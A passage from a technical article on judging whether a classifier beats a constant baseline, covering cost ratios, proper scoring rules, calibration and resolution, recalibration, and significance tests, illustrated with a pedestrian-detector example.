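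Ferrer shows that net benefit equals p − min(p, (1 − p)/r) × the normalised expected cost. The two measures therefore always give the same answer on whether a classifier beats the best constant decision, but the value to beat is always 1 for normalised expected cost and changes with p and r for net benefit. The classifier's net benefit of 0.048 is positive, so a reader could mistake it for a gain without also seeing the best constant decision's 0.055. Ferrer prefers normalised expected cost for this reason.

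A decision curve plots net benefit against t, usually with lines for treating everyone and treating no one, so the reader can see where the classifier is above both. The classifier in the running example makes the same decisions for any t between 0.01 and 0.99, and its curve is the highest of the three for t between 0.055 and 0.556. Those limits are the shares of unflagged and flagged frames that contain pedestrians, and they correspond to the cost ratios of 17.2 and 0.8 found above. Always braking is better below that range, and never braking is better above it.

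### One cost ratio or a range

The main argument for a single cost ratio is that a deployed system acts on one threshold, so its developers have accepted some ratio whether or not they wrote it down. An evaluator who doesn't choose a ratio still gets one from the metric, even if the metric seems neutral. Accuracy uses a ratio of 1, and balanced accuracy uses the test set's N/P. Stating the costs and the deployment prior also makes results comparable across test sets with different class frequencies.

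The argument against using a single cost ratio is that often nobody knows the ratio, or people rightly disagree about it. Flores and colleagues' example is criminal sentencing. The jurist Blackstone held that convicting one innocent person is as bad as letting ten guilty ones go, Benjamin Franklin put the number at 100, and a survey of American law students about a burglary case found a median of 5. In prostate screening, patients differ in how they value survival against the side effects of treatment, and more research won't remove the difference. Experts who can't give an exact ratio can usually give an upper and a lower bound, so Flores and colleagues propose averaging the cost over that range.

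Researchers disagree about whether averaging net benefit over thresholds is meaningful. Steyerberg and Vickers, who work on decision curves, concluded that it was not very meaningful. Flores and colleagues attribute the problem to how net benefit is scaled. It gives a successful treatment the same value for every patient, although a patient who dreads the side effects presumably gains less from it. Other ways of scaling the cost avoid this problem, and averaging over all possible cost ratios leads to the Brier score and log-loss.

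The range is more useful than an average for finding out whether a classifier does worse than a constant. If everyone concerned agrees that a miss is 2 to 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier in the running example beats both constants throughout that range. If the plausible range is 10 to 30, its ratio to the best constant goes from 0.60 to 1.71, and an average would hide the fact that some users gain from the classifier while others would do better without it. The evaluator should also state the class prior, because the limits between which the classifier is worth using depend on it. On the quiet road with 1% pedestrians, those limits are cost ratios of 8.8 and 189.

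The table gives each metric's value for a constant guess and for the running example.

| Metric | Constant guess | Running example | Shows a loss to the majority guess? | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | max(p, 1 − p) = 0.90 | 0.91 | Yes, if the constant's value stands beside it | Unequal costs |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.728 | Only if the classifier loses at every cost ratio | Too many flags on a rare class |
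| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.477 | Only if the classifier loses at every cost ratio | Reference falls as excess flags increase |
| MCC | Undefined; 0 on average for a random guess | 0.478 | Only if the classifier loses at every cost ratio | As balanced accuracy; also varies with how often the classifier flags |
| F1 | 2p/(1 + p) = 0.182, always flagging | 0.526 | No | True negatives |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.728 | No | Threshold, calibration and class prior |
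| Average precision | p = 0.10 | 0.328 | No | Threshold and calibration |
| Net benefit, r = 20 | max(0, p − (1 − p)/r) = 0.055 | 0.048 | Yes, at r = 1 | A positive value can still be a loss to always flagging |
| Normalised expected cost, r = 1 | 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Users with other costs |
| Normalised expected cost, r = 20 | 1 | 1.16 | Compares with always flagging, the cheaper constant here | Users with other costs |

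## Scoring probabilities against the prior

Some systems pass on a probability instead of a decision. A car's planner may combine the camera's output with a radar reading, and a doctor may weigh a stated 5% risk against the patient's history. The evaluator must then score the probabilities themselves and compare the result with the score from outputting the deployment prior for every input.

### Proper scoring rules

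A scoring rule ℓ(q, k) assigns a loss to a predicted distribution q when the true class turns out to be k. If the classes occur with frequencies p, a program that always outputs q has an average loss of

L(q, p) = Σ p(k) ℓ(q, k), summed over the classes k.

The rule is *proper* if L(q, p) is never lower than L(p, p), and *strictly proper* if the two are equal only when q = p. The deployment prior is therefore the best constant prediction, and its average loss, L(p, p), is the value a classifier has to beat. The excess L(q, p) − L(p, p) is the *divergence*, the average penalty for predicting q when the true frequencies are p.

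Some natural-looking scores are not proper. Suppose an evaluator scores pedestrian probabilities by their absolute distance from the outcome, which is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for an empty frame. If 10% of frames contain pedestrians, a constant output q has an average loss of 0.1 + 0.8q. The true rate of 0.10 has a loss of 0.18, while an output of 0 has a loss of only 0.10, so developers who minimised this loss would choose 0 and rule out pedestrians in every frame.

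The error rate is proper but not strictly proper, provided the system always picks the more probable class. Outputs of 0.10 and 0.40 both lead to "no pedestrian", so they get the same score. Ferrer and Ramos explain how to build a proper rule from any table of costs. The loss for an output is the cost of the decision that would be best if the output were correct. A proper score therefore measures how well someone would do by trusting the probabilities.

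### Log-loss, the Brier score and their baseline values

Log-loss and the Brier score are the most common strictly proper rules. For log-loss, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the prior's score is its entropy, as derived above for constant predictions. The Brier score for two classes is the average of (q − y)², where y is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 otherwise. A constant output q scores

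p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Predicting the same probability q for every case gives the lowest Brier score, p(1 − p), when q equals the share of positives p. For the 1,000 frames, this minimum is 0.09, while predicting the balanced training prior of 0.50 scores 0.25.

With more than two classes, the squared differences are usually summed over all classes, and the prior scores Σ p(k)(1 − p(k)). Ferrer instead divides the sum by the number of classes, K. With two classes, Ferrer's version matches the formula above, and the undivided sum is twice as large. With ten equally common classes, the prior scores 0.90 by the undivided sum and 0.09 by Ferrer's version. A classifier that scores 0.12 by Ferrer's version is a third worse than the prior, but a reader who compared it with 0.90 would think it was much better.

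Dividing by the baseline removes this problem, as long as both figures use the same convention. The normalised log-loss is the classifier's log-loss divided by the entropy of the deployment prior, and it is the same in nats and in bits. A value above 1 means the classifier does worse than the baseline. For the Brier score, the usual normalised form is the skill score introduced above, where a value below 0 means the classifier does worse than the baseline. Speech researchers report a measure closely related to normalised log-loss, the log-likelihood-ratio cost.

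In the running example, the classifier's log-loss, calculated above, is 1.30 times the prior's, which is clearly worse. Its Brier score is very slightly better than the prior's, at 0.0883 compared with 0.0900, which gives a skill of +0.019.

### When a classifier loses to the prior

To see where the loss comes from, group the test frames by the classifier's output. Within a group the classifier acts as a constant prediction, since every frame there received the same probability s. If a share c of the group's frames shows a pedestrian, the group's average log-loss is H(c) + KL(c, s), by the formula for constant predictions. Let E stand for the average over groups, weighted by their size. Then

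log-loss = E[H(c)] + E[KL(c, s)].

The term E[KL(c, s)] is the calibration loss. It is zero if every stated probability matches the observed share. The term E[H(c)] is the uncertainty that remains for a user who knows both the output and how often frames with that output contain a pedestrian. The mutual information between output and class, I, is by definition the reduction in uncertainty that the output provides, H(p) − E[H(c)]. Substituting this into the equation gives

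log-loss − H(p) = E[KL(c, s)] − I.

The mutual information is the classifier's resolution under log-loss. A classifier therefore does worse than the deployment prior exactly when its calibration loss exceeds its resolution. The same proof works for several classes if s, c and p are lists of probabilities.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the Brier version in 1973:

Brier score − p(1 − p) = E[(s − c)²] − E[(c − p)²].

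Here the calibration loss is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed shares, and the resolution is the variance of the observed shares. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the result to every strictly proper score and any finite number of classes. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) also derives the log-loss form with its information terms.

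In the running example, 55.6% of the flagged frames and 5.5% of the others contain a pedestrian.

| | Log-loss (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment prior | 0.3251 | 0.0900 |
| Minus resolution | 0.0696 | 0.0205 |
| Plus calibration loss | 0.1681 | 0.0188 |
| Classifier | 0.4236 | 0.0883 |
| Classifier after ideal recalibration | 0.2555 | 0.0695 |

The 90 flagged frames account for 0.123 of the 0.168 nats of calibration loss under log-loss. The classifier assigns each of them a 99% probability of being positive, but only 55.6% are.

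The training prior scores H(p) plus its divergence from the deployment prior. By the same equation, a classifier does worse than the training prior only if its calibration loss exceeds its resolution plus that divergence. The classifier here can therefore beat the balanced training prior and still do worse than the deployment prior.

Resolution can be low because the input contains little information about the class or because the classifier discards some of that information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado illustrate the second case with two equally common kinds of input, where the event happens in 90% of cases of one kind and 10% of the other. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A classifier that outputs 0.9 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second would score 0.09. Adjusting the first classifier's outputs afterwards cannot recover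 the difference of 0.16, because both kinds of input have the same output.

### Estimating the two terms

The running example has only two output values, so the shares are easy to count. A real network gives almost every image a slightly different probability. If each image forms its own group, every observed share is 0 or 1, and the formula gives the highest possible resolution however poor the classifier is. The evaluator therefore has to pool similar outputs.

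Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use isotonic regression, which sorts the cases by output and merges neighbouring groups until the observed share never falls as the output rises. This leaves no bin widths to choose, and neither the calibration loss nor the resolution can be negative. Ferrer instead fits a recalibration map on separate data and defines the calibration loss as the drop in the score when the map is applied to the test set. Isotonic regression on the test labels tends to overstate the calibration loss because it partly fits noise, while a poor map fitted on separate data understates it. The choice of method affects how the evaluator splits the gap between the classifier and the prior into calibration and resolution, but not the size of that gap.

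Dimitriadis and colleagues applied their method to day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The best constant forecast had a log-loss of 0.614. Forecasts from the Royal Observatory of Belgium and Trinity College Dublin had similar resolution (0.135 and 0.128), but their calibration losses were 0.036 and 0.101. This gave the Belgian forecast a log-loss of 0.515 and the Dublin forecast 0.587. Poor calibration cancelled about four fifths of the improvement that the Dublin forecast's resolution could have given it over the constant forecast.

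### What recalibration can guarantee

Ideal recalibration replaces each output s with the class share c observed among deployment cases with that output. The calibration loss falls to zero and the log-loss becomes H(p) − I. Because the mutual information I is never negative, the recalibrated classifier cannot do worse than the prior. If the outputs carry no information, every c equals p and the classifier matches the prior. The argument holds for every proper score, and Bröcker shows that no other forecast computed from the same outputs has a better expected score.

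In the running example, ideal recalibration changes 0.99 to 0.556 and 0.01 to 0.055. The log-loss falls to 0.2555, which is 0.79 times the prior's log-loss, and the Brier skill rises to 0.23. When a system's ratio is above 1, Ferrer and Ramos say its developers can either replace it with the prior or recalibrate it.

Developers don't know the true shares, so they have to estimate a map g from labelled data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the resulting score exceeds the ideal one by the average divergence between the true share c and its estimate g(s). The recalibrated classifier therefore still scores worse than the prior if this divergence is larger than the resolution.

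A small sample can produce such errors. Suppose the developers have labels for only 30 unflagged frames and use the share that show a pedestrian as the new output. Although 5.5% of all unflagged frames show a pedestrian, there is an 18% chance that none of the 30 does. In that case, the map would change 0.01 to 0, and the log-loss would become infinite at the first missed pedestrian.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that recalibration did milder harm on German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and two combinations of them, fitted monotone recalibration maps on separate data, and repeated this over 100 random splits. Recalibration raised the mean test log-loss of all four models. It rose from 0.565 to 0.640 for the logistic regression, and from 0.496 to 0.601 for the plain average of the logistic regression and the random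 forest. The Brier scores rose by at most 0.006. This is probably because their default method, isotonic regression, produces a step function whose end steps can be at or near 0 and 1, where a mistake adds far more to log-loss than to the Brier score. A map with one or two parameters is less flexible, so it fits less of the noise in a small sample.

More labels don't help if they come from the wrong population. Suppose the developers recalibrate the pedestrian detector perfectly on a balanced set, where half the frames show a pedestrian and each class looks the same as on the road. The flagged frames get 0.918 and the others 0.344, which are the correct shares for that set. On the road, where 10% of frames show a pedestrian, these outputs have a log-loss of 0.520 and a Brier score of 0.157. The original outputs scored 0.424 and 0.088, so recalibration has made both scores worse, and the classifier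 now loses to the prior on both. Ferrer and Ramos warn that a change of conditions seems to harm calibration more than it harms the ability to separate the classes, so the calibration data need to represent deployment especially well.

Recalibration also has to be the last step. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado construct two perfectly calibrated models whose average is not calibrated. The event never happens when both models output 0.25 and always happens when both output 0.75. Developers who calibrate each member of an ensemble and then average the outputs therefore need to check the calibration of the average.

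### Why log-loss and the Brier score can give opposite results

Both scores can be written as averages over the cost ratios discussed above. A user who trusts the probabilities flags a frame if its probability exceeds a threshold t, which corresponds to a cost ratio of (1 − t)/t. If the output is always 0.10, this user flags every frame when t is below 0.10 and none when it is above. The prior therefore leads to the lower-cost constant decision at every ratio, so comparing a classifier's score with the prior's compares its decisions with the best constant decision at each ratio, averaged over all ratios.

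For a decision threshold t, Dimitriadis and colleagues set the penalty for a false alarm to 2t and the penalty for a miss to 2(1 − t). With these penalties, the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log-loss weights each threshold by 1/(2t(1 − t)), which is 2 at t = 0.5 and about 50 at t = 0.01 and t = 0.99.

The classifier in the running example does better than the best constant decision only between the thresholds of 0.055 and 0.556 found above. It does worse from 0.01 to 0.055 and from 0.556 to 0.99, and performs the same outside those ranges. With equal weights, the gains add up to 0.0205 and the losses to 0.0188, so the classifier's Brier score is slightly better than the baseline's. With the log-loss weights, the gains are 0.0696 and the losses 0.1681, because much of the range where the classifier does worse is close to 0 or 1, where these weights are largest. The total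 gains are the resolution in the table, and the total losses are the calibration loss. An ideally recalibrated classifier would keep the gains and avoid the losses, since its outputs would lead the user to a constant decision wherever that is better.

The Brier score's equal weights depend on the cost scale, so they don't make it the neutral choice. Ferrer and Ramos use a different scale, on which a miss costs 1/t and a false alarm costs 1/(1 − t). The ratio between the two costs is the same, but on this scale log-loss has equal weights and the Brier score gives less weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. At t = 0.01, a miss costs 100 and a false alarm 1.01, compared with 1.98 and 0.02 on the scale of Dimitriadis and colleagues. The choice depends on why the costs are so unequal. If a miss is catastrophic, as when a car hits a pedestrian, the scale of Ferrer and Ramos is more realistic, which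 favours log-loss. If a miss is an ordinary nuisance and a false alarm costs almost nothing, the Brier score fits better.

### Whether a few confident errors should decide the result

A common objection to log-loss is that a few errors can outweigh thousands of good predictions. In the running example, the 90 wrong frames account for 98% of the classifier's total log-loss. The table shows what happens if the classifier flags the same frames but outputs more or less extreme probabilities.

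| Outputs | Log-loss | Normalised log-loss | Brier score | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.316 | 0.97 | 0.0835 | +0.072 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.424 | 1.30 | 0.0883 | +0.019 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.623 | 1.92 | 0.0898 | +0.002 |
| 1 and 0 | Infinite | Infinite | 0.0900 | 0 |

The four versions make identical decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but their normalised log-loss ranges from slightly better than the prior to infinitely worse. The Brier score barely changes because no single error can add more than 1 to the total.

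The Korean Space Weather Agency's solar-flare forecast had an infinite log-loss, which requires only one day on which it gave a probability of 0 to what then happened. Its Brier score was 0.184, better than the 0.211 of the best constant forecast, and its Brier calibration loss was only 0.007. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues cite, considered such an infinite penalty "unacceptable". Ranking this forecast below a constant for every purpose does seem harsh, especially if the zero came from rounding a small probability.

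Ferrer takes the opposite view. She argues that a system for reading medical images probably should not be used in practice if it sometimes, even rarely, assigns a 0% probability of a tumour to a patient who has one. With a bounded score, such cases could go unnoticed among thousands of correct results.

The errors matter most when another program uses the probability in its own calculation. Suppose a car combines the camera's probability with a radar echo that is 50 times as likely if a pedestrian is present, and that the two sensors err independently within each class. For an unflagged frame, the correct camera probability of 0.055 gives a combined probability of 74%. The classifier's output of 0.01 gives 34%, and an output of 0.001 would give about 5%. An output of exactly 0 gives 0 however strong the radar evidence is, because zero odds multiplied by any number are still zero.

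The objection is right if a system only compares its output with one fixed threshold. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 then has no effect, and the normalised expected cost at the relevant cost ratio is a better measure than either probability score. Developers can also clip outputs, for example to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, which caps the loss at 6.9 nats per frame. An evaluator should clip only if the deployed system does, since otherwise the score is for a safer system than the one in use.

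### Why calibration error cannot replace the comparison

Many machine-learning papers judge probabilities by the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the predicted probabilities into bins, usually 10 to 15, and takes the absolute difference in each bin between the average prediction and how often the predicted outcome occurred. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by bin size. A low ECE means that the predicted probabilities are about right on average within each bin.

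The constant prior is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. A comparison by ECE would therefore favour the baseline over every classifier with any calibration error, including very good ones. ECE estimates a form of calibration loss but leaves out resolution, and whether a classifier does worse than the prior depends on the difference between the two.

A good classifier and a bad one can therefore have the same ECE. The running example has an ECE of 0.08 and a normalised log-loss of 1.30. A detector that outputs 0.92 for every pedestrian frame and 0.08 for every empty one also has an ECE of 0.08, but it separates the classes perfectly and has a normalised log-loss of 0.26.

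ECE also depends on the bins. With all 1,000 frames of the running example in a single bin, the average output would be 0.0982 and the observed share 0.10, for an ECE of 0.002, because the overestimate on flagged frames almost exactly offsets the underestimate on the rest. Ferrer adds that the usual multiclass version checks only the probability of the top class, so it can miss serious errors in the others.

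Researchers often report accuracy or AUC next to ECE to make up for the information ECE leaves out. Ferrer and Ramos object that two separate metrics cannot show which of two systems is better if each system wins on one of them. The two metrics also don't show whether a system does worse than the prior. The running example has an accuracy of 0.91, above the majority guess, and an ECE of 0.08, but its log-loss is 30% higher than the prior's. Ferrer and Ramos would keep calibration measures for development, where a large calibration loss is a sign that remapping the outputs is worth trying before retraining the model.

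## Testing whether the loss to the baseline is real

The scores so far come from one sample of 1,000 frames, and another 1,000 frames from the same road would give slightly different scores. A loss to the baseline can be due to chance or a mistake in the test, and an evaluator should rule out both before changing the system.

### Differences on the same frames

The classifier and the baseline should score the same items. The evaluator subtracts the baseline's loss from the classifier's on each item and reports the mean of these differences with an interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for tests of language models, but they apply to any score that is an average over items. If dᵢ is the difference on item i and d̄ is the mean difference over n items, the standard error is

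SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ),

and the 95% interval is d̄ ± 1.96 × SE. The formula treats the items as random draws from a larger population, such as all the frames the camera might record on that road.

In the running example, each type of frame has a single difference for each score. Positive numbers mean that the classifier does worse.

| Frames | Number | Errors, against the majority guess | Log-loss, against the deployment prior | Cost at r = 20, against always braking |
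|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, flagged | 50 | −1 | −2.293 | 0 |
| Pedestrian, not flagged | 50 | 0 | +2.303 | +20 |
| Empty, flagged | 40 | +1 | +4.500 | 0 |
| Empty, not flagged | 860 | 0 | −0.095 | −1 |
| Mean difference | | −0.010 | +0.099 | +0.14 |
| Standard error | | 0.0095 | 0.037 | 0.144 |
| 95% interval | | −0.029 to 0.009 | 0.027 to 0.170 | −0.14 to 0.42 |

Only the log-loss deficit is established, because only its interval excludes zero. The model's better accuracy, worse cost and better Brier score could all be due to chance. The Brier score advantage is 0.0017, with an interval from 0.015 worse to 0.018 better.

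Miller recommends paired differences because two models usually do badly on the same questions, and subtracting removes that shared variation. For log-loss, ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error from 0.037 to 0.047. But pairing can widen the interval when the baseline is a constant decision. Always braking has zero cost on the 50 frames where the classifier's misses cost 20 each, so the two costs are negatively correlated. The paired standard error of 0.144 is still the correct one, although an unpaired calculation would give 0.138.

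### McNemar's test for accuracy

For accuracy, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the discordant items, which one predictor gets right and the other gets wrong. If b items favour the classifier and c favour the baseline, the test statistic is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

When the baseline always predicts "no pedestrian", the two predictors disagree only on frames the classifier flags, so the test checks whether more than half of the flags are correct. The classifier is right on 50 of these frames and wrong on 40, which gives z = 10/√90 = 1.05 and p of about 0.29. If the two predictors were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise in about 29% of samples.

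The exact version of the test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 40 in 90 tosses of a fair coin, which gives p = 0.34 here. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split, which gives 0.29. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact version's false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses real differences too often. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%. The rate for the version based on z exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues recommend either the mid-p version or the one based on z, and advise against ever reporting the exact version.

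### Intervals for log-loss and cost

Log-loss and cost take more than two values, so the evaluator needs the confidence interval for a mean difference. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which works poorly when a few items make up most of the total. The approximation is reasonable with 90 confident errors but would not be with three. If the model assigns the true class a probability of exactly 0 on even one item, the mean log-loss is infinite and has no interval.

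The other common method is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws 1,000 frames from the test set with replacement and recalculates the difference, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple mean, but useful for complicated estimators or sampling schemes. Normalised scores are one such case, because both the classifier's loss and the baseline's loss vary from sample to sample. In the running example, the standard large-sample approximation for a ratio gives intervals of about 1.08 to 1.53 for the normalised log-loss of 1.30, and 0.84 to 1.47 for the normalised expected cost of 1.16. Neither method can account for a kind of error that never occurred in the sample.

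How many frames would settle the question of cost? If the mean difference stayed at 0.14 and the frames varied as much as before, the interval would exclude zero at roughly 4,100 frames. But even if 0.14 is the true deficit, about half of all samples of that size would show a smaller one and leave the question open. Miller's sample-size formula allows for this. To detect a true difference δ with 80% probability at the 5% level, the evaluator needs

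n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d)/δ²

items. For the cost deficit, this gives about 8,300 frames.

Sampling frames by class requires far fewer of them. About half of the uncertainty about cost comes from the miss rate, which the evaluator estimated from only 100 pedestrian frames. Nearly all the rest comes from the share of frames with a pedestrian, which varies between random samples. Suppose the evaluator collects 500 frames with a pedestrian and 500 without, then weights the class averages 10 to 90 as described earlier. If the rates stay the same, the deficit is again 0.14, but its standard error falls to 0.046 and the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.23. These 1,000 frames can therefore give a more precise estimate than 4,100 random ones, provided the 10% share is known from elsewhere.

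### Frames that are not independent

These calculations assume that the frames are independent, but frames from a car come in sequences. If the classifier misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian a tenth of a second later. The same problem arises with several scans from one patient or recordings of one speaker.

The remedy is to treat each scene, patient or speaker as one cluster. Miller's clustered standard error adds together the products of the deviations dᵢ − d̄ for every pair of items in the same cluster:

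SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of (Σ over items in the cluster of (dᵢ − d̄))² ).

If errors within a cluster tend to go the same way, the inner sums are large and the interval widens. On three language-model tests with related questions, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones. The largest ratio was for DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

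If the frames in the running example had clustered as strongly as the questions in the middle test, the interval for the log-loss deficit would run from −0.04 to 0.23 and no longer exclude zero. For clusters of equal size m whose differences have an average correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the 1,000 frames came from 100 clips of 10 frames each, a correlation of 0.10 would make the log-loss deficit uncertain. The finding that the classifier does worse than the prior therefore depends on how the frames were collected, so a report should give the number of scenes as well as frames.

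A bootstrap has to draw whole clusters too. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, does this because resampling single items understates the error. A mixed-effects model instead estimates the variation between clusters separately. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that such a model uses one pooled figure for all clusters, while Miller's formula remains valid if items are much more alike in some clusters than in others. Neither method is reliable with only a few clusters, because ten thousand frames from six drives, for example, are closer to six independent observations than to ten thousand.

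Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) found in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses* that when each person contributes several data points to a brain-imaging dataset, this grouping biases accuracy as well as the significance tests. Developers should therefore keep each person's data entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

### Error in the estimated prior

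The baseline has its own sampling error because its prior is estimated from data. If those data are the test labels, the effect is the 0.0005 nats noted above, which is negligible beside a standard error of 0.037.

A prior estimated from a small independent sample is a weaker baseline than the true deployment prior, so it makes the classifier look slightly better. With m labels, its expected log-loss is about 1/(2m) nats above the entropy, or 0.010 nats for 50 labels. To include this error in the interval, the evaluator can redraw the 50 labels as well as the test frames in each bootstrap round, then recalculate the baseline.

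If the appearance of each class stays the same, no change in the pedestrian share would make the classifier beat the baseline on log-loss. At a pedestrian share π, the classifier's log-loss is 2.308π + 0.214(1 − π), which exceeds the entropy of the class distribution at every possible share. The gap is smallest, at 0.098 nats, when π is about 11%.

The result on cost is less certain. At a cost ratio of 20, the classifier has a higher cost than always braking only if pedestrians appear in more than 8.7% of frames. The 1,000 frames give a range of 8.1% to 11.9% for that share, which includes 8.7%, so uncertainty about the prior alone leaves the result open. At this ratio, always braking has a lower cost than never braking only if the share is above 1/21, or 4.8%. An evaluator whose estimate is close to that point should compare the classifier with both constant decisions.

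### Many slices at once

An evaluator who tests enough slices will find some losses by chance. If a classifier exactly matches the baseline in 20 independent slices, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Holm's method limits the chance of making even one false claim to 5%. The evaluator sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, accepting results until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false claims among the claims made to 5%, at least when the tests are independent. The evaluator finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/k, and accepts the results with the i smallest p-values. *evalci* offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, including those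 a user might want to leave out of the report.

The running example has four comparisons, counting the Brier score. The log-loss deficit has a p-value of 0.007, below Holm's first threshold of 0.0125, so it remains significant after the correction. If 0.007 had been the smallest p-value among 20 slices, the threshold would have been 0.0025 and the evaluator could not have claimed a loss in that slice.

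Such a correction reduces false alarms but misses more real losses, which may be the worse mistake in a safety test. It seems better to find suspect slices with Benjamini–Hochberg and then test them on fresh data. Repeated testing of a live system also needs a correction, because each new test is another chance of a false alarm. An evaluator who wants to claim that the classifier beats the baseline in *every* slice doesn't need a correction, because each slice must pass its own test. A slice with too little data then counts against the claim, whereas a search for losses would overlook it.

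### Swapped and misaligned labels

A test can be faulty even when its interval is narrow. The labels are the first thing to check, especially if the classifier scores below chance on a balanced set.

Labels are *swapped* when the evaluation code reads the probability of "pedestrian" as the probability of "no pedestrian", often because two programs number the classes differently. Every right decision then counts as wrong. In the running example, accuracy would fall from 0.91 to 0.09 and AUC from 0.728 to 0.272. An AUC well below 0.5 on a large test set is a reason to inspect the class numbering. AUC can also fall below 0.5 with correct labels if a cue the classifier learned indicates the opposite class in deployment, so the evaluator should look at some of the images before concluding that the labels are swapped.

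Labels are *misaligned* when they belong to other items, for example because one program sorted the files by name and another by date. The outputs are then unrelated to the labels. If the labels of the running example were shuffled, about 9 of the 90 flags would fall on frames labelled as containing a pedestrian. The expected accuracy would be 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the majority guess, and the expected log-loss would be 0.80 nats, about 2.5 times the prior's. AUC would be close to 0.5. An overconfident classifier that has learned nothing would get the same scores, so the scores alone can't identify the fault.

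In video, the labels may lag behind the frames by a fraction of a second. The evaluator can shift the labels a few frames in each direction and recalculate the score, which should be best with no shift. For other data, a good check is to run the same code on data where the classifier's performance is already known, such as the developers' own validation set.

In a blog post on *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience*, Etzel (2016) gives similar advice to a reader whose classifier used brain activity to predict which of two sounds a subject had heard. Its accuracy was about 30%, but rose to 50% when the reader shuffled the labels. Etzel suspected mislabelling or another processing error and proposed a positive control, an easier task that must work if the data are good. In this case, the task was to distinguish sound from silence using activity in the brain's auditory areas.

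### Cross-validation that works against the classifier

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, or *folds*, hold out one fold at a time, train a model on the rest and test it on the held-out fold. In the leave-one-out version, each fold is a single item. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows how the leave-one-out version can produce results far below chance.

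Removing an item changes the class prior of the remaining data in the opposite direction. If N items have a share μ of positives and the held-out item has label y (1 for positive, 0 for negative), the training share is

(μN − y)/(N − 1).

With 50 positive and 50 negative images, the share of positives in the training set is 49/99 = 0.495 when the held-out image is positive and 50/99 = 0.505 when it is negative. A baseline that outputs this share scores every positive below every negative, so its AUC is 0. The held-out image always belongs to the minority class in the training set, so guessing the majority class gives an accuracy of 0 instead of 0.5, and a useless classifier could easily beat either baseline.

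A trained model's score also drops if its outputs stay close to the training prior. Austin and colleagues generated random features and random labels, for which a fair test should give an average AUC of 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, whose outputs were further from the prior, averaged 0.48. The effect also depended on regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model simple. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0 with the strongest penalties and 0.48 with the weakest. Developers who choose the penalty by leave-one-out testing may therefore pick one that is too weak.

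On real data, how much leave-one-out testing lowers the AUC depends on how much the model has learned. In 49 public datasets, each cut to 50 items, the median AUC of logistic regression was 0.74 with leave-one-out testing and 0.81 after correction. The uncorrected AUC was 0 in several datasets, while no corrected AUC was below 0.4. For four published medical models with AUCs around 0.7 to 0.8, the correction raised the AUC by only 0.005 to 0.021.

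Removing one more training item at random, from the class opposite to the held-out item's, corrects the bias by giving every training set the same class shares. Folds with exactly equal class shares also work, but they aren't always possible. Folds of five items can match a dataset with 20% positives but not one with 10%, where the bias remained. Austin and colleagues advise against adjusting the outputs afterwards by the training average, because this can make a useless model look good.

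The effect on log-loss is much smaller. In the example with 100 images, the training prior scores 0.703 nats instead of 0.693. A reply in *Recent paper*, a discussion on the forum of the statistical software Stan, makes the same point. It adds that two models tested on the same data tend to have similar biases, which largely cancel in the difference.

Even when balanced folds keep the class frequencies from shifting, the features can still shift between the training and test sets. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, found below-chance accuracy in small samples with weak effects. If the held-out members of a class happen to lie above the class average, the remaining members must lie below it. When two classes are nearly alike, their averages can then fall in opposite orders in the training and test sets. Etzel demonstrates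 this with 12 points per class, drawn from distributions centred on −0.1 and 0.1. Holding out four points from each class reversed the order, and the classifier got one of the eight held-out points right. Etzel concludes that researchers should treat such results as poor performance, not as a sign of learning in reverse.

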